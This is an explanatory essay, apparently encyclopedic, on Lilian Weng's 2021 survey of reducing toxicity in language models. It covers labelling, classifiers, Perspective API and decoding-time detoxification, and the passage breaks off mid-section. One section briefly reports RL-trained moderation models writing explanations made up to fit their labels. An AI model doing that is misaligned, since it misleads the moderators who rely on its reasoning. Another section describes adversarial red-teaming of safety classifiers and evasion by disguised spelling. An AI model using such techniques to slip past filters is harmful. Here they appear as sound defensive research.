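# Lilian Weng's "Reducing Toxicity in Language Models" (2021)

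## What the post covers and what it leaves out

*Reducing Toxicity in Language Models* is a survey article on how to keep AI systems that write text from producing insults, threats, hate speech and similar material. Lilian Weng, who then led a research team at the AI company OpenAI, posted it on her blog Lil'Log on 21 March 2021, about 20 months before ChatGPT came out. The blog estimates a reading time of 22 minutes. Weng explains and compares other researchers' work and presents no new experiments. Her reference list has fifteen papers, all from 2017 or later.

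In *Welcome to Lil'Log*, Weng describes the blog's contents as "learning notes" going back to 2017. OpenAI's interview *The power of continuous learning* (2022) gives Weng's reasons for starting it. Weng had come late to deep learning, found it hard to keep so many papers in order, and believed that the best way to learn something is to be able to teach it correctly. The toxicity post reads like notes in places. For example, after describing one experiment on training classifiers, Weng wonders how the model would have done if trained on both kinds of data together, and adds that the answer did not seem to be in the paper.

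The subject was close to Weng's job. After two and a half years on OpenAI's robotics team, which taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, Weng took over the Applied AI Research team at the start of 2021. In the OpenAI interview, Weng was proud of three safety projects there: test data for measuring how readily a pretrained model produces hateful, sexual or violent text; a detailed taxonomy of unwanted content, with a classifier to detect it; and techniques for making unsafe output less likely. The post covers much the same steps, although Weng does not connect it to these projects. Weng later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, reported that Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on using AI models to build better ones.

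### Why a language model produces toxic text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes text by choosing one token after another. After "The train was", a good model gives "late" a high probability and "purple" a very low one. The model learns most of this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting text that comes mostly from the web. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as polite dialogue.

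Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. The program can always choose the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A developer can intervene at this step to make some tokens less likely. A classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score for how likely that text is to belong to a category, such as "toxic".

The toxicity comes in with pretraining. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

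$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the training text, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Suppose the text is an abusive forum comment and the model gives the next abusive word a probability of 1%. That word adds about 4.6 to the total, but at 10% it would add only about 2.3. Training therefore raises the probability of the abusive word just as it would for a word in an encyclopedia article, because the formula is the same for both. Weng writes that pretrained models "unavoidably acquire certain toxic behavior and biases from the Internet".

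Even a small tendency toward toxicity matters when a model generates a lot of text. If one output in 100 were toxic, a user who generated 100 outputs would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one toxic one. Weng reports a 2020 experiment in which Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from each of several pretrained models without prompts. They scored the texts with Perspective API, a free service from Google Jigsaw that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. For every model, the highest score in a batch of 100 texts averaged above 0.5.

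### Three definitions and a borderline sentence

Weng begins with two difficulties. Unsafe content comes in many kinds, including abuse, hate speech, stereotypes, cyberbullying and identity attacks, which may or may not need different treatment. There is also no widely agreed way to define or categorise them, partly because people from different social backgrounds perceive the same words differently. Weng admits to "still struggling to find a concrete definition of toxic content" and quotes three definitions from the literature instead.

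Perspective API's developers define a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Kurita and colleagues (2019) look at the people who receive a message and call it toxic if it could hurt or offend them, as racist or hateful remarks can. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) use "toxic" as an umbrella term and note that other researchers use "offensive", "abusive" or "hateful" for different kinds of toxic language or for related phenomena.

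The three sound alike, but a sentence can fit one without fitting the others. For example, "Anyone who still believes that should not be allowed to vote" contains no slur or swear word and names nobody.

Perspective's definition requires the labeller to consider the sentence's effect on the conversation. The sentence is probably toxic by that definition, because it is disrespectful and a person who holds the belief may well leave. Under Kurita and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the recipients. A believer would probably take offence, but perhaps nobody would in a group that all rejects the belief. If the mere possibility of offence is enough, the sentence is toxic, but so is much ordinary political argument. The umbrella definition helps least, because a labeller still has to decide whether the sentence is offensive, abusive or hateful, and whether it is hateful depends on what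 "that" refers to. The sentence is a jibe if "that" is the claim that the Earth is flat, but if it is the central doctrine of a religion, the writer is proposing to take the vote away from a religious group.

Weng does not choose among the three. She argues that the methods in the post will work with "some form of definition of toxicity", such as the one in the instructions given to annotators, the people who label example texts. She says that how to define toxicity properly, and therefore how to collect accurate labels, is out of scope.

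This is a reasonable decision for a survey of methods, because a procedure for lowering the probability of unwanted words works the same way whichever words are unwanted. The drawback is that whoever writes the instructions then decides what the finished system will suppress, so two systems built on different instructions can both have "low toxicity" while suppressing different things.

Careful instructions do not remove the problem either. DeepMind (2021), Google's AI laboratory, warned when presenting its own work on toxicity that such judgements are subjective and depend on the raters, their cultural background and the context they infer. Weng makes a similar point about annotators' backgrounds and recommends recruiting a diverse group, but also lists majority voting among the good practices. These two recommendations conflict somewhat: if four of five annotators do not hold the belief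 in the sentence above, they can outvote the one person the sentence is aimed at.

Leaving the definition of toxicity open also tends to let the measurement tool set it. Most of the post's detoxification results for a language model's own output rely on Perspective's scores, so in practice the methods reduce toxicity as Perspective defines it. Weng warns in one case that an evaluation based on Perspective cannot capture harms outside its categories, such as gender bias.

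Weng set aside the question of what toxicity labels stand for, but two papers from later in 2021 reported results that bear on it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that an automatic tool still gave. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* reports a more direct harm. Detoxified models became less useful on African-American English and on text that mentions minority identities, which the researchers traced to accidental correlations in the toxicity datasets. A model can learn to avoid a group's name simply because it occurs often in abusive text.

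### The order of the post

After the definitions, Weng discusses categories and presents one scheme in detail. Zampieri and colleagues (2019) ask whether a text is offensive, then whether it has a target, and then whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. This separates cases that a single "toxic" label would merge. Swearing about the weather and insulting a colleague are both offensive, but only the insult has a target. The scheme would not help with the sentence about voting, because the annotator must still decide first whether that sentence is offensive.

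The post then covers data collection, including who labels the examples, how to check their work, and how to expand a small labelled set into a large one. The part on detection covers classifiers and how people evade them, Perspective API and its known biases, and a method for prompting a language model to detect whether a text has an unwanted attribute.

The part on detoxification, which means any change to a model or its use that makes toxic output less likely, is the longest and most mathematical. Weng starts with lists of blocked words, then describes a method that uses the model's own response to a description of toxic text to steer it away from such text. Much of the rest covers text style transfer, which rewrites an offensive sentence as a civil one with the same content, and includes the training objectives of three such systems. This is a lot of space for a technique that cleans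 up sentences people have already written, and it reflects the literature of the time, much of which dealt with abusive comments people posted on social media.

The last main part describes a whole system, the safer chatbot design that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. The design includes a classifier that checks both the user's messages and the bot's replies, training that makes unsafe replies less likely, a detector for sensitive topics such as medical advice, and a method for reducing gender bias. An appendix lists six datasets, all in English.

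| Dataset | Text | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech and Offensive Language (2017) | about 25,000 tweets | hate speech; offensive but not hate speech; neither |
| Jigsaw Toxic Comments (2018) | about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages | seven classes, including threat, insult, identity hate and non-toxic |
| Jigsaw Unintended Bias (2019) | about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform | toxicity, its sub-types, and mentions of identities |
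| OLID (2019) | 14,100 tweets | Zampieri and colleagues' three-level scheme |
| SOLID (2020) | more than 9 million tweets | the same scheme, with labels from models |
| RealToxicityPrompts (2020) | 100,000 sentence snippets from the web | Perspective API scores |

The right-hand column shows how unsettled the categories were. A tweet labeled "offensive but not hate speech" in the 2017 set has no exact equivalent among the seven Jigsaw classes, and software labeled the two newest sets. People wrote nearly all the text to other people in public. The post discusses conversations between a person and a chatbot only when it covers the chatbot design.

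### Methods that belong to other posts, or to later years

The post mentions two well-known steering methods without explaining how they work. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a small classifier to nudge a model's internal state as it generates text, and GeDi uses a second language model to reweight the candidates for the next token. Weng explains both in an earlier, longer post, *Controllable Neural Text Generation*, dated 2 January 2021. In the toxicity post, GeDi appears only in the sentence that refers readers to that earlier post. PPLM appears there too, and again in a comparison of detoxification methods by Gehman and colleagues, where it was among the more successful.

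The January post also has a documented use, which the toxicity post lacks. *Controllable Neural Language Generation* (He, 2022), a talk based on the January post, credits it on the opening slide. The blog as a whole certainly had readers. Weng told OpenAI about receiving thank-you emails and being surprised by the blog's popularity among machine-learning researchers. In 2021 Weng also gave an invited talk at a workshop on how the field shares scientific understanding. Neither the blog's popularity nor the invited talk shows that the toxicity post changed anyone's practice.

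Filtering the pretraining data is an obvious remedy if toxicity comes from web text, but the post gives it only a few lines, in the account of Xu and colleagues' chatbot. They filtered out text based on their safety classifier or on who wrote it. Weng reports a drawback of this approach, which is that a model that has never seen toxic language may not respond to it properly and may just repeat the user's insult.

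The post does not mention reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Weng knew the technique, since the January post has a section on OpenAI's own RLHF experiments from 2019 and 2020, and Weng's changes to that post after March 2021 concerned other topics. Those experiments dealt mainly with summarising and continuing text, which may be why they seemed to belong elsewhere. In October 2023 Weng named RLHF as an example of how OpenAI built safe default behaviour into its models, and in November 2024, in a post on how models exploit flaws in their training rewards, called it "a de facto method for alignment training".

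## Labelling toxic text and training a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so the procedure in the post starts with people labelling texts. Weng presents the scheme that Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues used to build the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), described in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019). The scheme's three questions, introduced above, are level A (is the tweet offensive?), level B (does it have a target?) and level C (what kind of target?). Any swearing counts as offensive at level A.

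"Damn, I missed the bus again" is offensive under this scheme because it contains a swear word, but it has no target, so the labelling stops at level B. "The driver is an idiot" is offensive and targets an individual, while "Bus drivers are idiots" targets a group. Zampieri and colleagues write that many insults to groups correspond to hate speech, but few people would call the last example hate speech. Their group category covers any "common characteristic", while rules against hate speech usually protect only certain ones, such as religion or ethnicity. A platform that wanted to remove only hate speech would have to decide separately which group insults qualify.

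Each level also has less data than the one above. Of OLID's 14,100 tweets, 4,640 are offensive, 4,089 of those have a target, and only 430 of the targets are neither individuals nor groups. The effect on classifiers is easiest to see with three standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them, and it is low if either is low:

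$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best classifier that Zampieri and colleagues tested had an average F1 across the possible answers of 0.80 at level A, 0.69 at level B and 0.47 at level C. It did not correctly identify any "other" targets.

### Who labels, and how to check them

Weng lists four sources of labelled data, following a 2020 review by Vidgen and Derczynski. Experts, such as researchers who study prejudice, produce good labels but cost more. Crowdworkers, hired in large numbers through online platforms, make labelling easier to scale up but need closer checking. Professional moderators are experienced but likely to follow their own platform's goals. People can also write artificial examples to cover kinds of abuse that the data lacks.

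Crowdsourcing is the most common way to label toxic text, and most of the post's advice concerns it. Besides the diverse recruitment and majority voting discussed above, Weng recommends detailed instructions, because annotators otherwise rely on personal perception and find sarcasm hard to label. She also recommends test questions, which the OLID team used. The team had six experts label 300 trial tweets to get questions with known answers, and discarded the work of crowdworkers who got too many wrong. Even after this screening, the first two annotators of a tweet agreed on all three levels only about 60% of the time. When they disagreed, the team added a third annotator and took the majority vote.

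### Making a small labelled set larger

The post describes two ways to label more text with software, since human labelling is slow and expensive. In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018) started with a list of more than 800 offensive words. They ranked over 5,000 Reddit forums by how often these words occurred, assuming that forums where the words were common would also contain offensive comments that didn't use them. They then trained a first classifier on comments from the forums at the top and bottom of the ranking.

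In the second stage, they trained another classifier on human-labelled Wikipedia comments and used it to score comments in the ranked forums. They took 10 million comments from the worst forums, each scoring above 0.8 or containing a listed word, and 10 million from the mildest, each scoring below 0.3 and containing no listed word. They then trained a final classifier on these 20 million comments.

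The researchers tested the classifier on remarks people had made to chatbots. The word list alone had a precision of 99.4% but a recall of only 24.6%, for an F1 of about 39%. The final classifier reached 90.1% precision and 92.0% recall. It wrongly flagged some sentences of the form "X is the capital of Y", apparently because arguments about certain places are often heated. It also missed "You've done so well for someone with your education level". The cut-offs may partly explain such errors, since they exclude most comments that scored between 0.3 and 0.8, where many difficult cases probably lie.

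Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *SOLID*, relied on agreement among different models instead. They trained four models on OLID, ranging from a simple count of which words occur in offensive tweets to BERT, a large pretrained language model. All four then scored more than 9 million new tweets. The dataset gives the average of the four scores and how much they varied, so users can discard doubtful tweets. Models built in different ways should make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

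The extra data improved BERT's F1 where human labels were scarce, from 0.687 to 0.729 at level B and from 0.589 to 0.643 at level C. At level A, where OLID was already large enough, F1 fell slightly, from 0.816 to 0.809. On the harder tweets at level A, a list of 22 swear words scored 0.580, while BERT trained with the extra data scored 0.570. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that BERT was probably relying too much on swear words.

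### Build it, break it, fix it

Collecting offensive messages that the classifier misses can reduce this reliance. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a BERT classifier on the Jigsaw set of Wikipedia comments. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier with them and had the workers try to fool the new version. They did this for three rounds. For comparison, they trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier.

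The workers' messages changed as a result. Profanity appeared in about 18% of the ordinary offensive messages but only 1.2% of those in the third round of attacks. Workers used "not" more often, along with figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass". The table gives each classifier's F1 on offensive messages, in per cent.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on attacks |
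|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because the team kept only attacks that had fooled it. The 67.6 somewhat overstates robustness, since the classifier that achieved it had trained on other messages from the same three rounds. The workers' scores are better evidence, because in each new round they faced a classifier that had not seen their messages. Their average score, out of five points, fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The added training also lowered the classifier's score on Wikipedia comments by about five points.

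Attacks became easier again when workers could reply within a conversation, and the workers' average rose to 2.89. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" seems harmless unless the reader knows that it answers "Should I hurt myself?" Letting the best classifier see the earlier turns raised its F1 on such replies from 59.0 to 66.4. Dinan and colleagues trained this classifier on both ordinary messages and attacks, a combination Weng wondered about in the post, but they did so for conversations rather than single messages. Weng also covers disguised spelling, which can weaken a classifier considerably.

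### What happened when Weng's team built one

Weng later helped build a classifier for OpenAI's own products. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023), on which she was a lead author, describes the work. The categories are sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most severe forms of the first three. Some academic datasets contain a large proportion of offensive text, but in a sample of real prompts to OpenAI's models, only 0.017%, or about one in 5,900, contained hateful threats.

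The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. Each batch combined random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In a test, this found 10 to 22 times as much undesired text as random sampling, depending on the category. The Reddit method did nearly the opposite, keeping mostly comments that were easy for its classifier.

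Rarity also makes it hard to check annotators. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of prompts, so an annotator who marked everything safe would be right about self-harm 99.96% of the time. The auditors therefore checked small samples from each category, drawing half from texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and half from texts that the classifier had scored above 0.5.

The team also wrote artificial examples to correct particular mistakes. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. The researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither the group's name nor the insult is hateful on its own.

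They measured the effect with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier's user must choose a score above which to flag a text, and a lower cut-off catches more undesired text but also flags more harmless text. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of undesired text in the test set, which is close to 0 for a rare category.

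Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. A further 60,000 labelled texts from real use helped far more, raising the score for hateful content to 0.843. Large amounts of unchecked artificial text made the classifier worse. This fits the SOLID result that machine-made labels help most when a project has few human ones.

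Markov and colleagues also compared their classifier with Perspective API. These are some of the AUPRC scores:

| Test set and label | Perspective | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw, insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw, identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| OpenAI's public set, hateful | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's public set, violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |

With one narrow exception, each classifier outperformed the other on the test whose categories its own developers had defined. OpenAI's classifier had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data, but Jigsaw's classifier still outperformed it on most of Jigsaw's labels. OpenAI's classifier has no "toxic" category, so the researchers used an approximate match. A claim that one toxicity classifier is better than another therefore means little without the definitions behind the test labels.

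### Perspective API as the measure of toxicity

This matters because the post relies on Perspective. Even in the self-diagnosis experiments, where a language model itself judges a text, Perspective's score counts as the right answer. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service and argue that it was never fit for such a central role.

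Weng points out that a Perspective score expresses how likely a text is to have an attribute, such as being an insult, not how severe the insult is. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so they can overstate the likelihood where toxic text is rarer. For example, if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a chance of about 11% on a website where only 3% of the comments were toxic.

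The labels behind Perspective's scores do not quite match the published definition either. The definition requires a text to be both uncivil and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let annotators apply the label for either reason alone. Perspective also scores a text without the conversation around it, although the experiment with replies showed how much context can matter.

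Weng acknowledged in 2021 that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African-American English. Hartmann and colleagues note that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. They also cite other researchers who found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages, and that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Outsiders cannot explain these differences because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

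Jigsaw also retrained the system without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the set of sentence openings that many detoxification studies use. They report that 49% fewer prompts were labelled toxic than in 2020, although their printed counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give a fall of 46%.

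A change of this size can distort comparisons between detoxification methods. Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers and score only their own output. If Perspective has since begun to give lower toxicity scores, the new method looks better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the toxicity score of one recent method fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, with no change to the text. On HELM, a public benchmark of language models, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. Readers can still compare the numbers in Weng's post within a single experiment, but not with results from other years.

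Developers who use Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished model face a further problem. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, filtering removes them from the training data, and the model then writes fewer of them. The model's score improves, even though the missing sentences were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective for filtering and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

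Their position paper does not measure how strong this loop is. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own bias tests, and that closed competitors may be no better. They cite a 2025 evaluation in which Perspective performed very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world text but still beat academic models. Perspective's faults are therefore a better reason to avoid treating any single classifier as the definition of toxicity than to reject Perspective in particular.

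In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will close the service on 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration. It explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones in the same way, but Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use for comparison.

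### Classifiers that read a policy

Newer alternatives include language models that take a written policy along with the text to be judged. An operator could tell such a model to ignore "Damn, I missed it again" and flag "The driver is an idiot", and could later reverse the rule without relabelling thousands of tweets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and writes out its reasoning before it decides. Unlike Perspective, it has open weights, so anyone can download it and keep using the same version.

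Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a smaller open-weight model with 9 billion parameters from the company Zentropi. In its training data, the same text appears with opposite labels under different policies, so the model has to follow the policy it is given and can't rely on what hate speech usually looks like. On the company's own tests, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech and 90% for toxicity, against 87% and 75% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. On an outside test of hate speech, the two tied at 84%.

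CoPE depends on policies that require little judgement. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept only policies that independent readers would apply almost identically, and avoided rules about a writer's intentions or the truth of a claim. They tested only English text, and the F1 for harassment was just 73%. Even a clear policy would not specify what "that" refers to in the earlier sentence about voting.

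A project may now need far fewer human labels, though it still needs some. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers at Meta that read a policy and were rewarded for good decisions. With this method, a few hundred expert examples often worked as well as tens of thousands in ordinary fine-tuning. When the reward depended only on the final label, however, the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced explanations to fit the label, which could mislead a moderator who relies on them to check decisions. The classifiers' confidence scores also bunched near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to choose a useful cut-off, although averaging over several attempts helped.

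Toxicity also still has no agreed definition. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) name inconsistent definitions as an obstacle to progress and offer a dataset with a unified definition. Models that classify text according to a written policy leave the definition to whoever writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track versions of these instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

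## Steering a trained model away from toxic text

Detoxification methods make a model less likely to write toxic text, whereas a classifier can only score text that already exists. Some methods train the model further, while others leave it unchanged and alter how it chooses each token.

Much of the evidence comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020), a test built from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It takes 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, cuts each in half, and uses the first half as a prompt for a language model to continue. A prompt counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5 on its own, which leaves about 77,000 non-toxic prompts.

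The researchers had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and calculated two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

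The second figure could arise even if far fewer than half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If every prompt were equally risky, a toxic rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce it, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. But some prompts were much riskier than others. The harmless-looking prompts that led every model to write toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

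### Changing the scores or the training

Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the score of token $w$, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Lowering one token's score by 2 makes it about 7.4 times less likely relative to every other token.

A word blocklist is the bluntest way to use this. Whenever a token would complete a banned word, the program sets that token's score to minus infinity, so its probability is zero. "People like you belong in a cage" would still get through, since each of its words is harmless. Blocklists also ban too much. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, point out that one list of 403 entries includes "tied up" and "make me some".

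Vocabulary shifting changes every token's score a little by adding $\beta W \cdot t$, where $t$ is a pair of numbers that stands for "toxic" or "non-toxic", $W$ holds each token's learned association with the two, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The shift depends only on the token, so it lowers the score of "stupid" as much in "there are no stupid questions" as in an insult.

Control tokens require further training. Gehman and colleagues began each of about 150,000 web documents with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker and continued GPT-2's pretraining on them. They then placed the non-toxic marker before each prompt. The documents were a random sample of a collection in which Perspective rates only about 2% as toxic, so the model may have seen too few toxic examples to learn much from the marker.

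For domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), the researchers continued pretraining without markers on another 150,000 or so documents from the least toxic 2% of the collection. They used Perspective both to choose these documents and to score the result, which may make the method look more effective than it is. But the training did change the model, since the same procedure with the most toxic documents raised the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.77.

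### PPLM and GeDi

PPLM adjusts the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A small classifier uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is toxic. PPLM then calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the hidden states that would most reduce the estimated toxicity, and moves the states slightly in that direction. The model recomputes its next-token probabilities from the altered states. PPLM repeats this up to ten times for each token, which makes it very slow.

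Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided most of this computation with a second, smaller language model. They trained it on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the label at the start, so that it can predict the next token under either label. Bayes' rule then turns the two predictions into the probability that the text will be non-toxic if it continues with a given token. In simplified form, with $c$ for "non-toxic" and $\bar{c}$ for "toxic":

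$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})}$$

The method then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by this value raised to a power ω > 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the small model gives an insult a probability of 0.02 at the start of a text under the non-toxic label and 0.08 under the toxic one. If the labels are equally common, the chance that a text beginning with this word is non-toxic is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2. For a neutral word with a probability of 0.05 under both labels, the chance is 0.5. With ω = 2, the insult's probability falls by a factor of 6.25 relative to the neutral word's.

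The small model runs only twice per step, once for each label. An ordinary classifier would have to process the text again with every possible next token, typically more than 20,000 of them. In experiments by Krause and colleagues, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.1. People rated 100 texts from each model on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average fell from 1.45 for untreated GPT-2 to 1.17 and 1.13 for two versions of GeDi, with no loss in the rated quality of the writing.

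### Which method worked best?

Gehman and colleagues compared all these methods except GeDi on GPT-2. The table gives the toxicity probabilities from the published version of their paper.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Control token | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word blocklist | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| DAPT | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

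The methods that needed less compute barely helped, and even with the best method, about half the toxic prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation. PPLM appears to have worked best, but it took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

PPLM's figures are not quite comparable with the rest because it generated fewer continuations per prompt, and so had fewer chances to produce something toxic. The table in the paper lists 25 continuations per prompt for all results, but according to the text, the researchers generated only 10 with PPLM because it needs so much computation. The appendix by Gehman and colleagues also lists 10.

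The paper gives no corrected figure, but a rough calculation can bound it. If PPLM's 0.17 is the result for 10 attempts, 83% of prompts led to no toxic text in 10. If attempts are independent, at least 0.83²·⁵, or about 63%, would lead to none in 25. PPLM's toxicity probability for 25 attempts would therefore be between 0.17 and about 0.37, reaching the upper limit if all prompts were equally risky. DAPT's 0.23 falls inside this range, so the experiment does not establish which of the two was better. PPLM would still beat the other three methods, though perhaps narrowly.

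The appendix lists two more differences between PPLM and the other methods. PPLM ran on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, while the others used one with 124 million. This probably mattered little, since the two untreated versions had the same toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts. PPLM also chose each token from the ten most likely, while the others drew from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. The limit of ten often excludes more unusual words, which may have reduced toxicity by itself.

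*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), published two months after Weng's post, tested every method with the same sampling rule and 25 continuations. It used a larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, or 1,000 for PPLM. The table also gives the perplexity of each method's output, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text. Lower is better, and a high value often indicates unnatural writing.

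| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

PPLM achieved almost nothing here. The number of attempts can't fully explain the contrast with the earlier result, because even 0.37 would have been a clear improvement on 0.48. Other possible causes are the ten-token limit, the different strength setting, and the new classifier that Liu and colleagues had to train for the larger model. Whatever the cause, PPLM's first place in 2020 seems to have depended heavily on the set-up.

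DExperts, the new method in this comparison, adds two fine-tuned language models to the original. The "expert" has trained on comments that no annotator called toxic, and the "anti-expert" on comments that at least half the annotators called toxic. At each step the program computes new scores:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

A token's score rises if the expert rates it higher than the anti-expert does ($z^{+} > z^{-}$) and falls if the expert rates it lower. Both models were trained on online comments, so their ratings of words that are merely typical of such comments largely cancel out.

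The human ratings show a smaller effect than the table does. When people compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This is consistent with the table, because most single continuations are harmless with or without steering, while toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25. Toxicity probability matters more to a developer worried about rare but serious failures. GeDi's high perplexity also fits poorly with the good quality ratings in its own paper, where the model always chose the most likely token instead of sampling at random.

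### Rewriting a finished sentence

Few pairs of rude and polite versions of the same sentence exist for training text style transfer models, so the systems in the post use cycle consistency. The model makes a toxic sentence civil, then turns the result back into a toxic sentence, and training penalises it if this differs from the original. If "Only an idiot would take this road" became "Have a nice day", the model could not recover the part about the road. Copying the input would also avoid the penalty, so two of the systems add a classifier that checks whether the style has changed. Laugier and colleagues' CAE-T5 (2021) instead fine-tunes T5, a pretrained Google model, with the word "civil" or "toxic" at the start to set the style. It is also trained to restore sentences with missing words. Weng reports that its output was more fluent than that of earlier systems and kept the content about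 as well, but changed the style less reliably.

### Using the model's own knowledge of toxicity

The methods so far need a word list, labelled examples or a classifier. Schick and colleagues asked whether a short description of the unwanted text would be enough, since web training data includes many discussions of insults and threats.

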